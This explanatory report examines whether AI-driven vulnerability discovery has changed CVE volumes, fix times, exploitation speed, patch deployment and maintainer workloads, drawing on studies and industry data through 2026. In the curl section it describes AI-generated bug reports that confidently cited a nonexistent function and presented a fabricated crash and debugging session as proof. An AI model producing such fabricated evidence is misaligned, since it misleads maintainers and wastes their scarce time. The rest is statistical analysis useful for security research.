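Bilge and Dumitras searched for attacks in data that the antivirus company Symantec had gathered from 11 million ordinary computers. They took malicious files that Symantec had already linked to known vulnerabilities and searched the download history for each file's first appearance. They counted a file as evidence of a zero-day attack if it appeared before the vulnerability was disclosed. They found 18 vulnerabilities attacked this way from 2008 to 2011, including 11 that nobody had known were used in zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The method can only find attacks that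 somebody eventually recognised, so 18 is a minimum.

In 2020, Householder and colleagues reported a median of 2 days and a mean of 91 days from a flaw's disclosure to public exploit code. The median has little room to fall, so if AI speeds up the writing of exploits, the effect should show mainly among flaws whose exploits used to take weeks or months to appear. The median could stay the same even if those exploits came sooner.

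### A study of the records up to October 2026

In November 2026, Lbath, Suri and colleagues published *SoK*, the broadest attempt to look for an effect of AI. They examined what AI systems have demonstrably done on real software, and then whether the public records have changed.

For the first question, they rated systems on a six-level scale of autonomy borrowed from self-driving cars. AI agents searched more than 50,000 papers, company reports and news items for evidence, and two of the researchers checked each of the 128 dated steps that resulted. They date the first system that found and confirmed flaws without human help to June 2025, and the first that patched them to October 2025. The June date relies on a company's account of its own product, and without that account it moves to August. Either way, any effect on the records should begin in the second half of 2025 at the earliest.

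For the second question they collected 503 statements by AI companies, software vendors, maintainers, government agencies and researchers about what AI would do to security. They reduced these to seven expectations, such as a surge of findings and faster attacks, and compared them with these records:

| Quantity | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and severity | The CVE List | 304,028 records from 2018 to October 2026 |
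| Time to fix | Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors | A sample of 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories since 2016 |
| Time to fix | The public bug tracker of Google's Chrome browser | Reports from outside the company |
| Time to attack | CISA's KEV catalogue | Flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record |
| Time to public exploit code | Two exploit collections and the code-sharing site GitHub | The first exploit published for each flaw |

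### More records, and more severe ones

Organisations published 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, about 2.3 times as many. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Assuming steady exponential growth between those two months,

doubling time = 9 months × ln 2 / ln(16,949 / 4,302) ≈ 4.5 months

January was not unusually quiet, since the monthly average for 2025 was just under 4,000. But the estimated doubling time depends heavily on which months are compared. The two ten-month totals, a year apart, imply a doubling time of about 10 months.

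The 4.5 months is close to the 4.7 months that AISI estimated for the doubling of AI's hacking time horizon, but this is probably a coincidence. There is no reason to expect the number of entries people publish to grow at the same rate as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

The 4.5 months also can't be attributed to AI alone. The number of records that credit an AI system with the discovery rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. That rise accounts for under 5% of the total increase in records, and the AI-credited share stayed between 2.4% and 2.8% in every quarter of 2026. Only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder and few mention a tool, so the true share is surely higher, but the records don't show by how much.

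Changes in record-keeping also contribute to the increase. Six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) account for two thirds of it. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that one of them, the security firm VulnCheck, scaled up its issuing of CVE records in the first half of the year.

Other details do point to AI. The increase extends to every type of flaw and about two thirds of the largest issuers, which is hard to explain by a policy change at a few organisations. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about flaws in their own software as a year earlier, while yearly growth since 2019 had never exceeded a factor of 1.3. Third parties published 1.6 times as many records. Lbath and colleagues take the difference as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far. The number of people and groups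 credited with a finding rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and newcomers received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025, as one would expect if a tool had made the work easier. AI is probably the largest new cause of the surge, though its share is unknown.

The surge may be near its peak, although the monthly counts were still rising in October. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites reports by the technology news site The Register that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, and that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the surge in patches had peaked.

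As the number of recorded flaws grew, so did the share that were severe. Most CVE records carry a severity score from 0 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as High or Critical. The share of scored records at that level rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. If the mix of issuers is held at that of 2025, the share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026, so the rise began before the surge and sped up during it. If the 56% applied to all October records, there were about 9,500 severe flaws that month, compared with a monthly average of roughly 1,800 in 2025. Severe flaws at least ten years old also turned up several times as often as before.

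It is less clear that AI finds more severe flaws than people do. Records crediting an AI system had about the same share of severe flaws as other records from the same issuers. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, sees mostly flaws of low or medium severity. Severity scores describe how bad an attack could be, but are a poor guide to whether anyone will try it.

### The time to fix

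The Zero Day Initiative gives a vendor 120 days to fix a flaw and publishes the dates of the report and the release. Although vendors now have twice as many flaws to deal with, the median time to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter has the highest median in the series, at 148 days, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so it could be the start of a slowdown or just noise.

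There are several reasons not to lean too hard on this flat line:

- A deadline of 120 days probably pulls the median towards it. Vendors who plan their work around the deadline will finish shortly before it whether they have spare capacity or not.
- The median covers only fixed cases, so it leaves out reports from the surge that are still open.
- The sample contains no advisory that credits an AI system. It can show whether AI findings have crowded out other work, but not how vendors handle the AI findings themselves.
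- It averages only about 32 advisories a quarter, too few to reveal a modest change.

Chrome's records show that its developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, they fixed the flaw in 16 to 26 days. Chrome is also among the six issuers behind most of the new records, so this is fairly good evidence that one well-funded team handled a surge without slowing down. The AI reports may have gone faster because they came with better demonstrations of the problem or concerned flaws that were easier to fix, but the reason is uncertain.

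Neither source covers the typical volunteer project. Most of the reports that AI companies and other finders sent in bulk to outside maintainers remain unfixed.

### The time to attack

CISA's catalogue also shows little change in the speed of attackers. For flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay before listing has been 2 to 5 days each year since 2022. CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record, with no trend. Public exploit code took a little longer to appear in 2026, with a median delay of 5 days, up from 1 or 2 days in the six preceding years.

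These figures lag behind what AI has done in demonstrations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, starting from the public patches, wrote exploits for browser flaws within hours. Attackers have used AI agents in several known incidents, but Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of real intrusions to such agents.

To give late attacks time to show up, Lbath and colleagues counted only records with at least 104 days of follow-up, which for 2026 means those published up to mid-July. The flat line therefore ends before the months with the most new records, and before August, when an open-weight model with hacking skills close to those of Mythos Preview became available to anyone. In a single case from October, also outside the period covered, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks of each other, and attackers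 tried to use it before the agreed disclosure date.

### How Mandiant's figures show a collapse

A much-quoted series from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, looks entirely different. It measures "time to exploit", the mean number of days from the release of a patch to the first observed attack. The figure fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated −7 days for 2025. Kutscher takes the negative number to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch exists.

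AI cannot have caused most of this fall. The series had already dropped from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software, and it fell only another 12 days after that, to −7. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

The series can also fall without attackers getting any faster. A mean below zero is only possible if the sample includes zero-days, which count as negative. The 2023 figure came from a study of 138 exploited flaws, of which 97 were zero-days. Suppose that attackers always hit zero-days 20 days before the patch and N-days 30 days after it, and that only the mix changes:

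| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days (attack 20 days before the patch) | 3 | 7 |
| N-days (attack 30 days after the patch) | 7 | 3 |
| Mean time from patch to attack | 15 days | −5 days |

The mean drops by 20 days, although a defender who installs patches has as much time as before. A few extreme cases can also lower the mean in this way. Bilge and Dumitras found that zero-day attacks began an average of 312 days before disclosure. A single attack that began 312 days before the patch would outweigh 44 attacks that began a week after it, so the mean can fall before the patch even when most attacks begin after it.

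### Other counts of the same race

Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) also describes a collapse, using the same CISA catalogue in which Lbath and colleagues found no trend. Between 2024 and 2025, the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. Rapid7 counted only flaws with a severity score of at least 7 and grouped them by year of publication. Unless it followed both years' flaws for the same number of days, those from 2024 had more time to be listed late, which would raise the 2024 mean in particular. Lbath and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding listings after 90 days, but they therefore can't detect changes among slower attacks. The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since Rapid7's 2025 median of 5.0 days falls within Lbath and colleagues' range of 2 to 5 days.

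Rapid7 counted the flaws that a public forecasting system gave at least a 70% chance of being exploited but that nobody had yet exploited. The number fell from 338 in 2024 to 65 in 2025, and the company concludes that attackers now use such flaws almost at once. But it also reports that the system's average scores dropped sharply in 2025, which would reduce the count even if attackers were no faster.

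VulnCheck keeps its own, larger list of exploited vulnerabilities, and its figures are mixed on whether attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) found that, of the 884 flaws added to the list in 2025, attackers had exploited 28.96% on or before the day their CVE record was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. Garrity put the share for the first half of 2026 at 23.43% of 495 flaws, about the same as in 2024. But the median time from CVE record to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

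The number of new flaws that attackers used within 31 days stayed about the same, at 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and about 200 in the first half of 2026. The fall in the median from 120 days to 80 may therefore be due to fewer very old flaws entering the list, rather than to faster attacks. Such lists also depend on who is watching for flaws. Garrity links the jump in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to companies that began numbering flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a popular system for building websites.

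These differences explain why the published averages range from a week before the patch to most of a year after disclosure:

| Source | From | To | Flaws counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Release of the patch | First observed attack | Exploited flaws, including zero-days | Mean down from 63 days (2018–2019) to about −7 (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA listing | Severe flaws, by year of publication | Median down from 8.5 to 5.0 days, mean from 61.0 to 28.5 |
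| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | CISA listing | Flaws listed within 90 days | Median 2 to 5 days, no trend |
| Garrity | CVE record | Earliest evidence of exploitation | All newly exploited flaws, of any age | Median down from 120 to 80 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Disclosure | First recorded exploitation | Flaws exploited after disclosure, of any age | Median 298 days |

The series from Lbath and colleagues is the most suitable for judging whether attackers have become faster at using newly disclosed flaws, because it treats every year alike. But it is of little use for studying attacks that start months after disclosure. Mandiant's series mixes zero-days with N-days, so we can't tell from it which of them changed. Steady growth in zero-days could explain the fall in Mandiant's series, but the zero-day shares in VulnCheck's and CISA's data don't show such growth. Mandiant's sample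 may differ because Mandiant investigates serious break-ins, where zero-days are probably more common.

### How good the dates are

All of these results depend on dates that are often wrong or missing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy have patch evidence for only 15.7% of their 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities. They found that only 875 of the exploitation dates were first-hand observations, nearly all from decoy machines. Most of the rest are the dates when vulnerabilities were listed. More than a thousand of the dates fall on days when somebody loaded a backlog into a catalogue or database. On 14 October 2023, for example, one organisation's entire history of 324 flaws was added at once.

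Excluding such days, along with pairs of dates too vague to put in order, left 366 vulnerabilities. The patch came first for 307 of them, by a median of 188 days, and evidence of exploitation came first for the other 59, by a median of 7.6 days. The 7.6-day figure is mostly the time from a catalogue listing to a fix from a distributor such as Red Hat, which packages other people's software. The true interval could be longer, because attacks usually start before the listing, or shorter, because the software's original authors may release a fix long before the distributor does.

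The two researchers also describe their own mistakes, which show how easily record-keeping errors can create an apparent trend. In their first measurement, 40% of the exploitation dates were the dates on which someone had published exploit code, because one data collector had filed them under the wrong heading. Correcting this cut the number of vulnerabilities "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. In another catalogue, 11% of the listing dates were copied from the time the CVE record appeared. Accepting those dates would have raised the count of early exploitation from 69 to 157.

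Incomplete coverage can also distort the results. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 610 days from disclosure to the first public exploit, compared with a few days in the other studies. Their data contain mostly exploits from one public archive and from chat channels, so code published elsewhere a year earlier would not appear.

This weakness directly affects the flat line for attacks. The times in CISA's catalogue end when CISA lists a flaw, which happens some time after the attack. If attackers cut their delay from four days to one while CISA took as long as before to gather evidence, the median would fall by at most three days, and by less if the evidence came in slowly. The fall from 8.5 to 5.0 days in Rapid7's figures could likewise mean that attackers sped up or that CISA did.

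### Two readings of the flat medians

The number of known flaws has doubled, but if the medians are roughly right, the time to fix them and the time to attack them have not changed. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations and say that the records are not yet enough to tell them apart.

One reading is that defenders produced fixes about as fast as reports arrived. Chrome seems to have done this, and three vendors shipped many times more fixes for their own code than they used to. Some organisations that use software have also added capacity. Hendrix and Faler mention that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos Preview had found. On this reading, defence has kept pace because fixing has grown along with finding, at least where the owner of the code has money and staff. The bulk reports that remain unfixed show that this has not happened everywhere.

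The other explanation is that attackers have not yet used the new tools at scale, or have used them in ways that the catalogues miss. The strongest models of early 2026 were available only to selected partners, most of them defenders. VulnCheck's figures fit this explanation. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The number of newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of new CVE records rose 45%.

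Attackers were already ignoring nearly all flaws, which may be a simpler explanation for why more flaws have not led to more attacks. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added about one flaw to its list of exploited flaws for every 70 new CVE records. If criminals are short of time, skilled people or ways to make money, rather than flaws, a larger supply of flaws will not speed them up. AI agents that carry out whole break-ins could ease those shortages, and the number of attacks could then rise quickly.

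Both explanations can be partly true, but they predict different things. If defenders have kept up with the surge, the time to fix should stay flat as reports keep coming. If attackers are merely late, the time to attack should start to fall for flaws published after August 2026. The October records will reach 104 days of follow-up in mid-February 2027.

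## How long fixes take to reach users, and the backlog of unfixed reports

Large vendors' times to fix have been steady, but they are measured only up to the release of a fix, which protects users only once it is installed. The hospital in the invented example took 79 days to install the Larkzip fix, and measurements of real machines suggest that this delay is fairly ordinary.

### From release to installation

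*The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) was the first systematic study of how patches for everyday programs spread. It used five years of records from 8.4 million Windows computers whose owners shared data with Symantec. The study traced how quickly patched versions replaced vulnerable ones for 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, including Chrome, Adobe Reader and Word.

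The vendors were prompt, and patching began within a week before or after disclosure for 77% of the flaws. Users were much slower. The median time for half of the vulnerable machines to get the patch was 45 days. Security analysts' machines reached that point in 18 days and software developers' in 24, so experts were faster but still took weeks. When an exploit came out, the median share of machines with the patch was at most 14%.

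Automatic updating helped patches reach more machines, and sooner. Chrome, which updated itself, was the only one of the ten programs whose patches reliably reached 90% of machines. Lbath and colleagues cite a median of 27 days for silent updates to reach half of the machines, compared with 41 days for manual ones. Saving two weeks is worthwhile, but 27 days is still long if attackers can write an exploit from the patch within hours.

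A computer can also hold several copies of the same flaw. Adobe Reader included its own copy of the code that played Flash animations, so updating Flash in the browser did not update the copy in Reader. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The patches for the two programs came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days, and attackers could use the first patch to work out how to attack the other program. Nappa and colleagues also built two working attacks on old copies that users had forgotten. In one, a malicious browser add-on overwrote part of an up-to-date Adobe Reader with the same part from an older version on the same disk.

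*Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019) studied 28,000 companies with 82 million client computers and 73 million public-facing servers between 2015 and 2017. The companies, which have staff to install updates, were faster than consumers, but patches for 12 common programs still took over six months on average to reach 90% of their computers. Server patches took more than nine months, although servers are exposed to the whole internet. All these companies bought security products from one vendor and agreed to share their data. Companies that buy no such products probably do worse, though some that refused to share data may be more careful.

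Companies vary widely around these averages. Cyberwatching.eu's *Why are systems (still) not updated after all these attacks*, a set of slides that seems to use the same data, compares companies with more than 1,000 computers. The ten best patched 90% of their machines in under 10 days, while the ten worst took 500 days. The best company was in the hotel and restaurant business and the worst was in capital markets. Months of delay are therefore not technically necessary, even for a large organisation.

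### More to patch each year

In 2025, organisations fully remediated only 26% of the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The median time to patch one completely rose from 32 to 43 days, and the median organisation had 50% more of them to patch. CyberScoop reports that the earlier median was 11 flaws per organisation and that the figures come from more than 13,000 organisations. Verizon's data end in November 2025, so the 2026 surge in flaws found by AI cannot have caused the slowdown.

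*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for the security company Qualys, describes more than a billion patching records that Qualys supplied to Verizon. The records count instances, roughly one flaw on one machine, and show how many remained open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. The 45% and 80 million figures below are calculated from Abbasi's other numbers.

| Year | Instances | Still open after 28 days | Share still open |
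|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 31 million | 45% |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | About 80 million | 27% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 184 million | 35% |

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of instances closed by day 28 grew about ninefold, from 38 million to 343 million. The total number of instances grew less than eightfold, so closures slightly outpaced the total, but the number of open instances still grew almost sixfold. In the last year, defenders fell behind by both measures, since closures rose by about 59% and the total by 78%. Some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, which would inflate the totals but not the shares.

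The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at 9 days throughout these years. That is compatible with Verizon's 43 days, because an organisation finishes with a flaw only when it patches the last affected machine. The 9-day median probably also leaves out instances that nobody has closed. About 9% of instances in 2025, some 47 million, had no prospect of being closed soon.

Abbasi concludes that more spending on staff or tools cannot close the gap, and repeats a suggestion in Verizon's report that the data may show a "speed of light" for patching by people. The evidence for such a limit is weak. The share still open fell from 45% to 27% in two years, so organisations were still getting faster as recently as 2024. One bad year with a 78% larger load looks like ordinary overload. Qualys also sells the automated patching that Abbasi recommends.

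### Servers that nobody updates

Installation of fixes can be far worse where no one is responsible for it. Ollama is a popular free program that lets people run open-weight language models on their own computers. It has no built-in password check, and many people leave it open to the internet, often by following standard set-up instructions. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for exposed Ollama servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026 and recorded the version each one reported.

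For each of five vulnerabilities, one study tracked the addresses running a version older than the fix. Tracking started when the fix was released or, for older fixes, on the first day with version data. By the last day of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of those addresses had upgraded, and another 30 to 65% had disappeared. Even excluding the addresses that disappeared, fewer than a tenth had upgraded.

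For one flaw that let attackers bypass authentication, a simple count would have made patching look much more common than it was. The share of all servers running a version older than the fix fell from 61% to 41% in two months, mainly because old servers went offline and new ones arrived with newer software. For a 2024 flaw that lets attackers run their own code, the share rose from 7.9% to 9.3% because people kept setting up servers with an outdated version.

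An internet address only roughly identifies a machine, because cloud companies reassign addresses and a server that changed address may have been upgraded when it moved. An old version number also does not prove that an attack would work, and people who leave a server open to the internet are presumably less careful than most. Still, this is some of the only direct evidence on how often people who run open-weight models update anything.

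### Which reports get a fix at all

For many flaws, nobody has written a fix that users could install. Lbath and colleagues compared nine programmes that report flaws and found that the share of reported flaws that were fixed varied with how the reports reached the code's owner.

OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, tests open-source projects continuously and sends its findings into their normal workflow. Other finders, such as Project Zero and Google with its AI agent Big Sleep, select a few reports and follow each one closely. A third group sends reports in bulk to maintainers who may not have asked for them. This group includes Anthropic; Patch the Planet, a programme run by the security firm Trail of Bits; syzbot, an automated system that tests the Linux kernel; and XBOW, a company whose AI agent reports flaws through the HackerOne platform.

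| How reports arrive | Programme | Data up to | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the owner's workflow | OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 2021 | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Curated | Project Zero | February 2022 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Curated | Big Sleep | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Curated | FuzzingBrain, an AI system | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| In bulk | syzbot, within 90 days | 2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
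| In bulk | Patch the Planet | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, reviewed by a firm first | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| In bulk | Anthropic, sent directly | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| In bulk | XBOW | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed before AI made it possible to send such reports to many more projects. Syzbot's 26% share comes from 2019 to 2023 and involved no language models, yet it is about the same as the shares for Patch the Planet and for Anthropic's reviewed reports. AI is therefore not a sufficient explanation for the low shares at the bottom of the table.

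Factors other than the reporting route may explain why some programmes get a larger share of their reports fixed. The programmes target different software, and their reports differ in severity and accuracy. Projects that join OSS-Fuzz probably have someone ready to deal with its findings. Most of the shares count every fix up to a certain date, so programmes with recent reports look worse because developers have had less time to fix the bugs. The fivefold gap between Anthropic's two groups suggests that outside review helps, but the reviewed reports may also have been older or more serious.

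Only a low share of the reports in Anthropic's two groups have led to fixes, but that still amounts to 629 fixes, over seven times as many as Big Sleep. Another 4,458 reports in these groups have no fix, though some will turn out to be mistakes or duplicates.

### The maintainer's side

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations. In 2025 the main problem with AI reports was that they were wrong. Lbath and colleagues put the confirmed share of curl's reports that year at about 5%. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, Stenberg (2026) describes one of the bad ones. It was polite and confident, but it cited a function that did not exist, and the crash and debugging session it presented as proof were made up. Checking such reports many times a day exhausted the maintainers. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards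 for reported flaws and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled them.

The reports then came back in large numbers, and this time most were sound. Stenberg thinks AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug matters for security. Many reports therefore correctly describe ordinary bugs. Duplicates are common because several people run the same tools on the same code.

Better reports have not reduced the workload of curl's maintainers. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and good ones take longer than bad ones because the maintainers can't dismiss them quickly. At four hours each, ten reports fill one person's working week. Once the maintainers have confirmed a flaw, they can usually fix it quickly. If curl is typical, tools that write patches will remove only a small part of the work, and a tool that could reliably distinguish vulnerabilities from harmless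 bugs would help more.

Stenberg quotes an estimate of the cost of this imbalance from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review each finding for half an hour would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting the cost of fixes. The ratio depends on the assumed half hour, but even at one minute per finding, the review would cost over ten times as much as the scan.

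Stenberg lists more than two dozen other projects under the same pressure, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and git, and describes them as understaffed, underfunded and overworked. That is one maintainer's judgement, and Firefox at least has paid staff. But according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, excess reports also forced HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty to close. Stenberg expects backlogs to grow for now and the flow of reports to slow eventually.

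### Fixes that exist but do not arrive

Some fixes sit in a project's code for months without reaching users. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim et al., 2026) looked at 20,951 vulnerabilities whose earliest trace on GitHub came before their public record. For 3,228 of them (15.4%), the gap was at least a year. In 94 of these slow cases that the researchers examined by hand, the median time to patch was 9 days, but the median time to disclosure was 619 days. Disclosure was often late because nobody had sent the details to the public database or because the developers had misjudged how serious the flaw was. Anyone who updated only after a security warning could have waited well over a year for the fix.

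Developers may also fix a flaw in a project's newest code but forget to fix it in the version people use. They work on a main copy of the code and publish releases from it at intervals. To protect users of a release they still support, they have to copy the fix into that release, which is called backporting. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searched popular projects for security fixes that had not been backported, and put the results "in the thousands" in an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). Most of the developers knew they were fixing a security flaw, and often named the security advisory in the public description of the change. Attackers can read that description to learn where the current release is vulnerable.

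Nisimi blames manual backporting. Only the maintainers know which releases they still support, and small teams tend to neglect the automation that would copy fixes to older releases. The count is Nisimi's own and probably includes some cases that no one could exploit. The search used to be very hard and is now easy, for attackers as well as researchers.

### The cost of hurry

Releasing fixes faster would shorten these delays, but rushed fixes can fail. In a 2017 study cited by Lbath and colleagues, Li and Paxson examined 4,080 security fixes and found that about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability. People wrote those fixes, well before the current pressure. At the same rate, a vendor that went from shipping 50 fixes a month to 500 would go from three or four incomplete fixes a month to about 35, and each would leave users wrongly believing they were safe.

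A fix that works can also break something else. Dumitraș (2015), one of Nappa's co-authors, describes a conflict between patching quickly to give attackers less time and not disrupting systems that depend on the old version. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of automated updates that replace vulnerable components in software projects. The projects accepted 65% of these updates, and 3% stopped the software from building. A failed build is a mild problem because developers notice it before users do, but small risks add up over many updates. If every update had an independent 3% chance of breaking something, 23 updates would have about a 50% chance of causing at least one breakage.

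In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite press reports suggesting that the rush to patch was breaking systems. This is plausible given the number of patches, since Microsoft alone had fixed a record 622 flaws in its July monthly update. But large organisations have outages for many reasons, and five in a week is weak evidence of a common cause. If administrators come to believe that rushed patching causes outages, they may start delaying updates again, which would undo some of the gains from automatic installation.

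### Shortening the wait

Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu version of Linux, is moving to a two-week release cycle for its kernel updates. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026), it cites the growing number of CVE records and the demand for faster fixes. With releases every two weeks, a finished fix waits a week on average for the next release, compared with two weeks under a four-week cycle. That saving is small compared with the months that installation can take. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how much a faster release schedule improves security.

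Canonical also aims to publish a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure. A workaround might switch off the vulnerable feature until the patch is ready. This could help more than the shorter cycle because it can protect users in the first days, when there may be no patch, but only if administrators read the advice and act on it.

Some organisations patch flaws they expect attackers to exploit, without waiting for CISA to list them. In Abbasi's data, they closed 63.7 million instances this way in 2025, 30% more than the year before. But the share closed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%, because the total number of instances grew faster. In June 2026, CISA introduced a three-day deadline for agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws. This is far shorter than the 43-day median that Verizon found, so the deadline can only work if the list of urgent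 flaws stays short.

Deadlines and advisories are unlikely to help with neglected machines such as the Ollama servers, since their owners may not be paying attention. Xu and colleagues suggest going through the hosting companies instead. Ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for about 47% of the exposed servers, weighted by the number of days each server was visible. Those providers could warn their customers or make new servers closed to the internet by default.

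## Whether searching uses up the supply of flaws

Each fix closes one flaw, however quickly it is written and installed. How much this helps in the long run depends on how easily attackers can find another. If flaws are sparse, each fix removes a significant share of the flaws attackers could use, and enough searching will leave them with very few. If flaws are plentiful, attackers find different ones, and defenders can keep fixing for years without becoming much safer. Lbath and colleagues take the word "sparse" from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote about the question in 2014.

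Suppose attackers and defenders each find 50 flaws at random in the same program. If the program contains N flaws, the expected number that both sides find is 50 × 50 / N.

| | 100 flaws in the program | 10,000 flaws in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that both sides find | 25 | 0.25 |
| Attackers' finds that still work after the defenders fix theirs | 25 | 49.75 |
| Flaws the defenders must fix to spoil half of the attackers' finds | 50 | 5,000 |

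With the same amount of work, defenders take away half of the flaws attackers have when there are 100 in total, but almost none when there are 10,000.

Nobody can count the flaws left in a large program, so researchers look for indirect signs. If the supply is shrinking, people should find fewer and fewer flaws in software that has stopped changing.

### Does the rate of finding fall?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a workshop paper from 2004, questioned whether the effort spent on finding flaws does any measurable good. The argument starts with a researcher who has found a flaw and could keep quiet about it. If the researcher discloses it, attackers learn of it and break into machines whose owners have not installed the fix. Call that damage C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no damage unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability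 p. In that case there is some damage from secret attacks, C_priv, and then C_pub as well once the flaw comes out. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do half as much damage as public ones, disclosure is worthwhile only if p is more than two thirds. When flaws are plentiful, p is tiny, so disclosure does more harm than good.

To estimate p, Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, to count the flaws found in four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) in each quarter after their release. Neither straight lines nor exponential curves fitted to the counts showed a significant decline. Rescorla then grouped flaws from a wider set of programs by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.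 Rescorla concluded that the rate of finding flaws might well be constant over long periods, in which case there was no reason to believe that disclosure reduces the damage from break-ins.

Each system had only 39 to 111 known flaws, too few to show that the rate was constant, since a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed. However, the index often listed only recent versions as affected, which made flaws look younger than they were. Rescorla points out that this error would exaggerate any decline, yet the data showed almost none.

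Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with better data on a single system, OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. They worked through its old source code by hand to find out when each flaw had entered. People reported 140 flaws between May 1998 and November 2005, of which 87 were already present in the version released in May 1998. Counting only those 87 keeps flaws in newer code from hiding a decline in reports of flaws in the older code.

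Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. According to a model of the trend, the rate slowed from one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, by which time people had found about two thirds of the old flaws. The two-thirds estimate is uncertain because it comes from a single model, the only one of seven that passed the tests for fit and prediction.

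The decline was also slow, and the first half of the old flaws took more than two and a half years to find. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had found a faster decline in OpenBSD, but Ozment later added a note that in a larger data set the decline started later and was slower.

The main weakness of Ozment and Schechter's result is that they had no measure of how hard people were searching. Reports also fall when researchers lose interest. The encryption library OpenSSL shows how much effort matters. The project received far more attention after the discovery in 2014 of Heartbleed, a severe flaw that exposed data on a large share of the world's web servers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that OpenSSL's developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016,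 and concludes that a low count may only mean that nobody is looking very hard.

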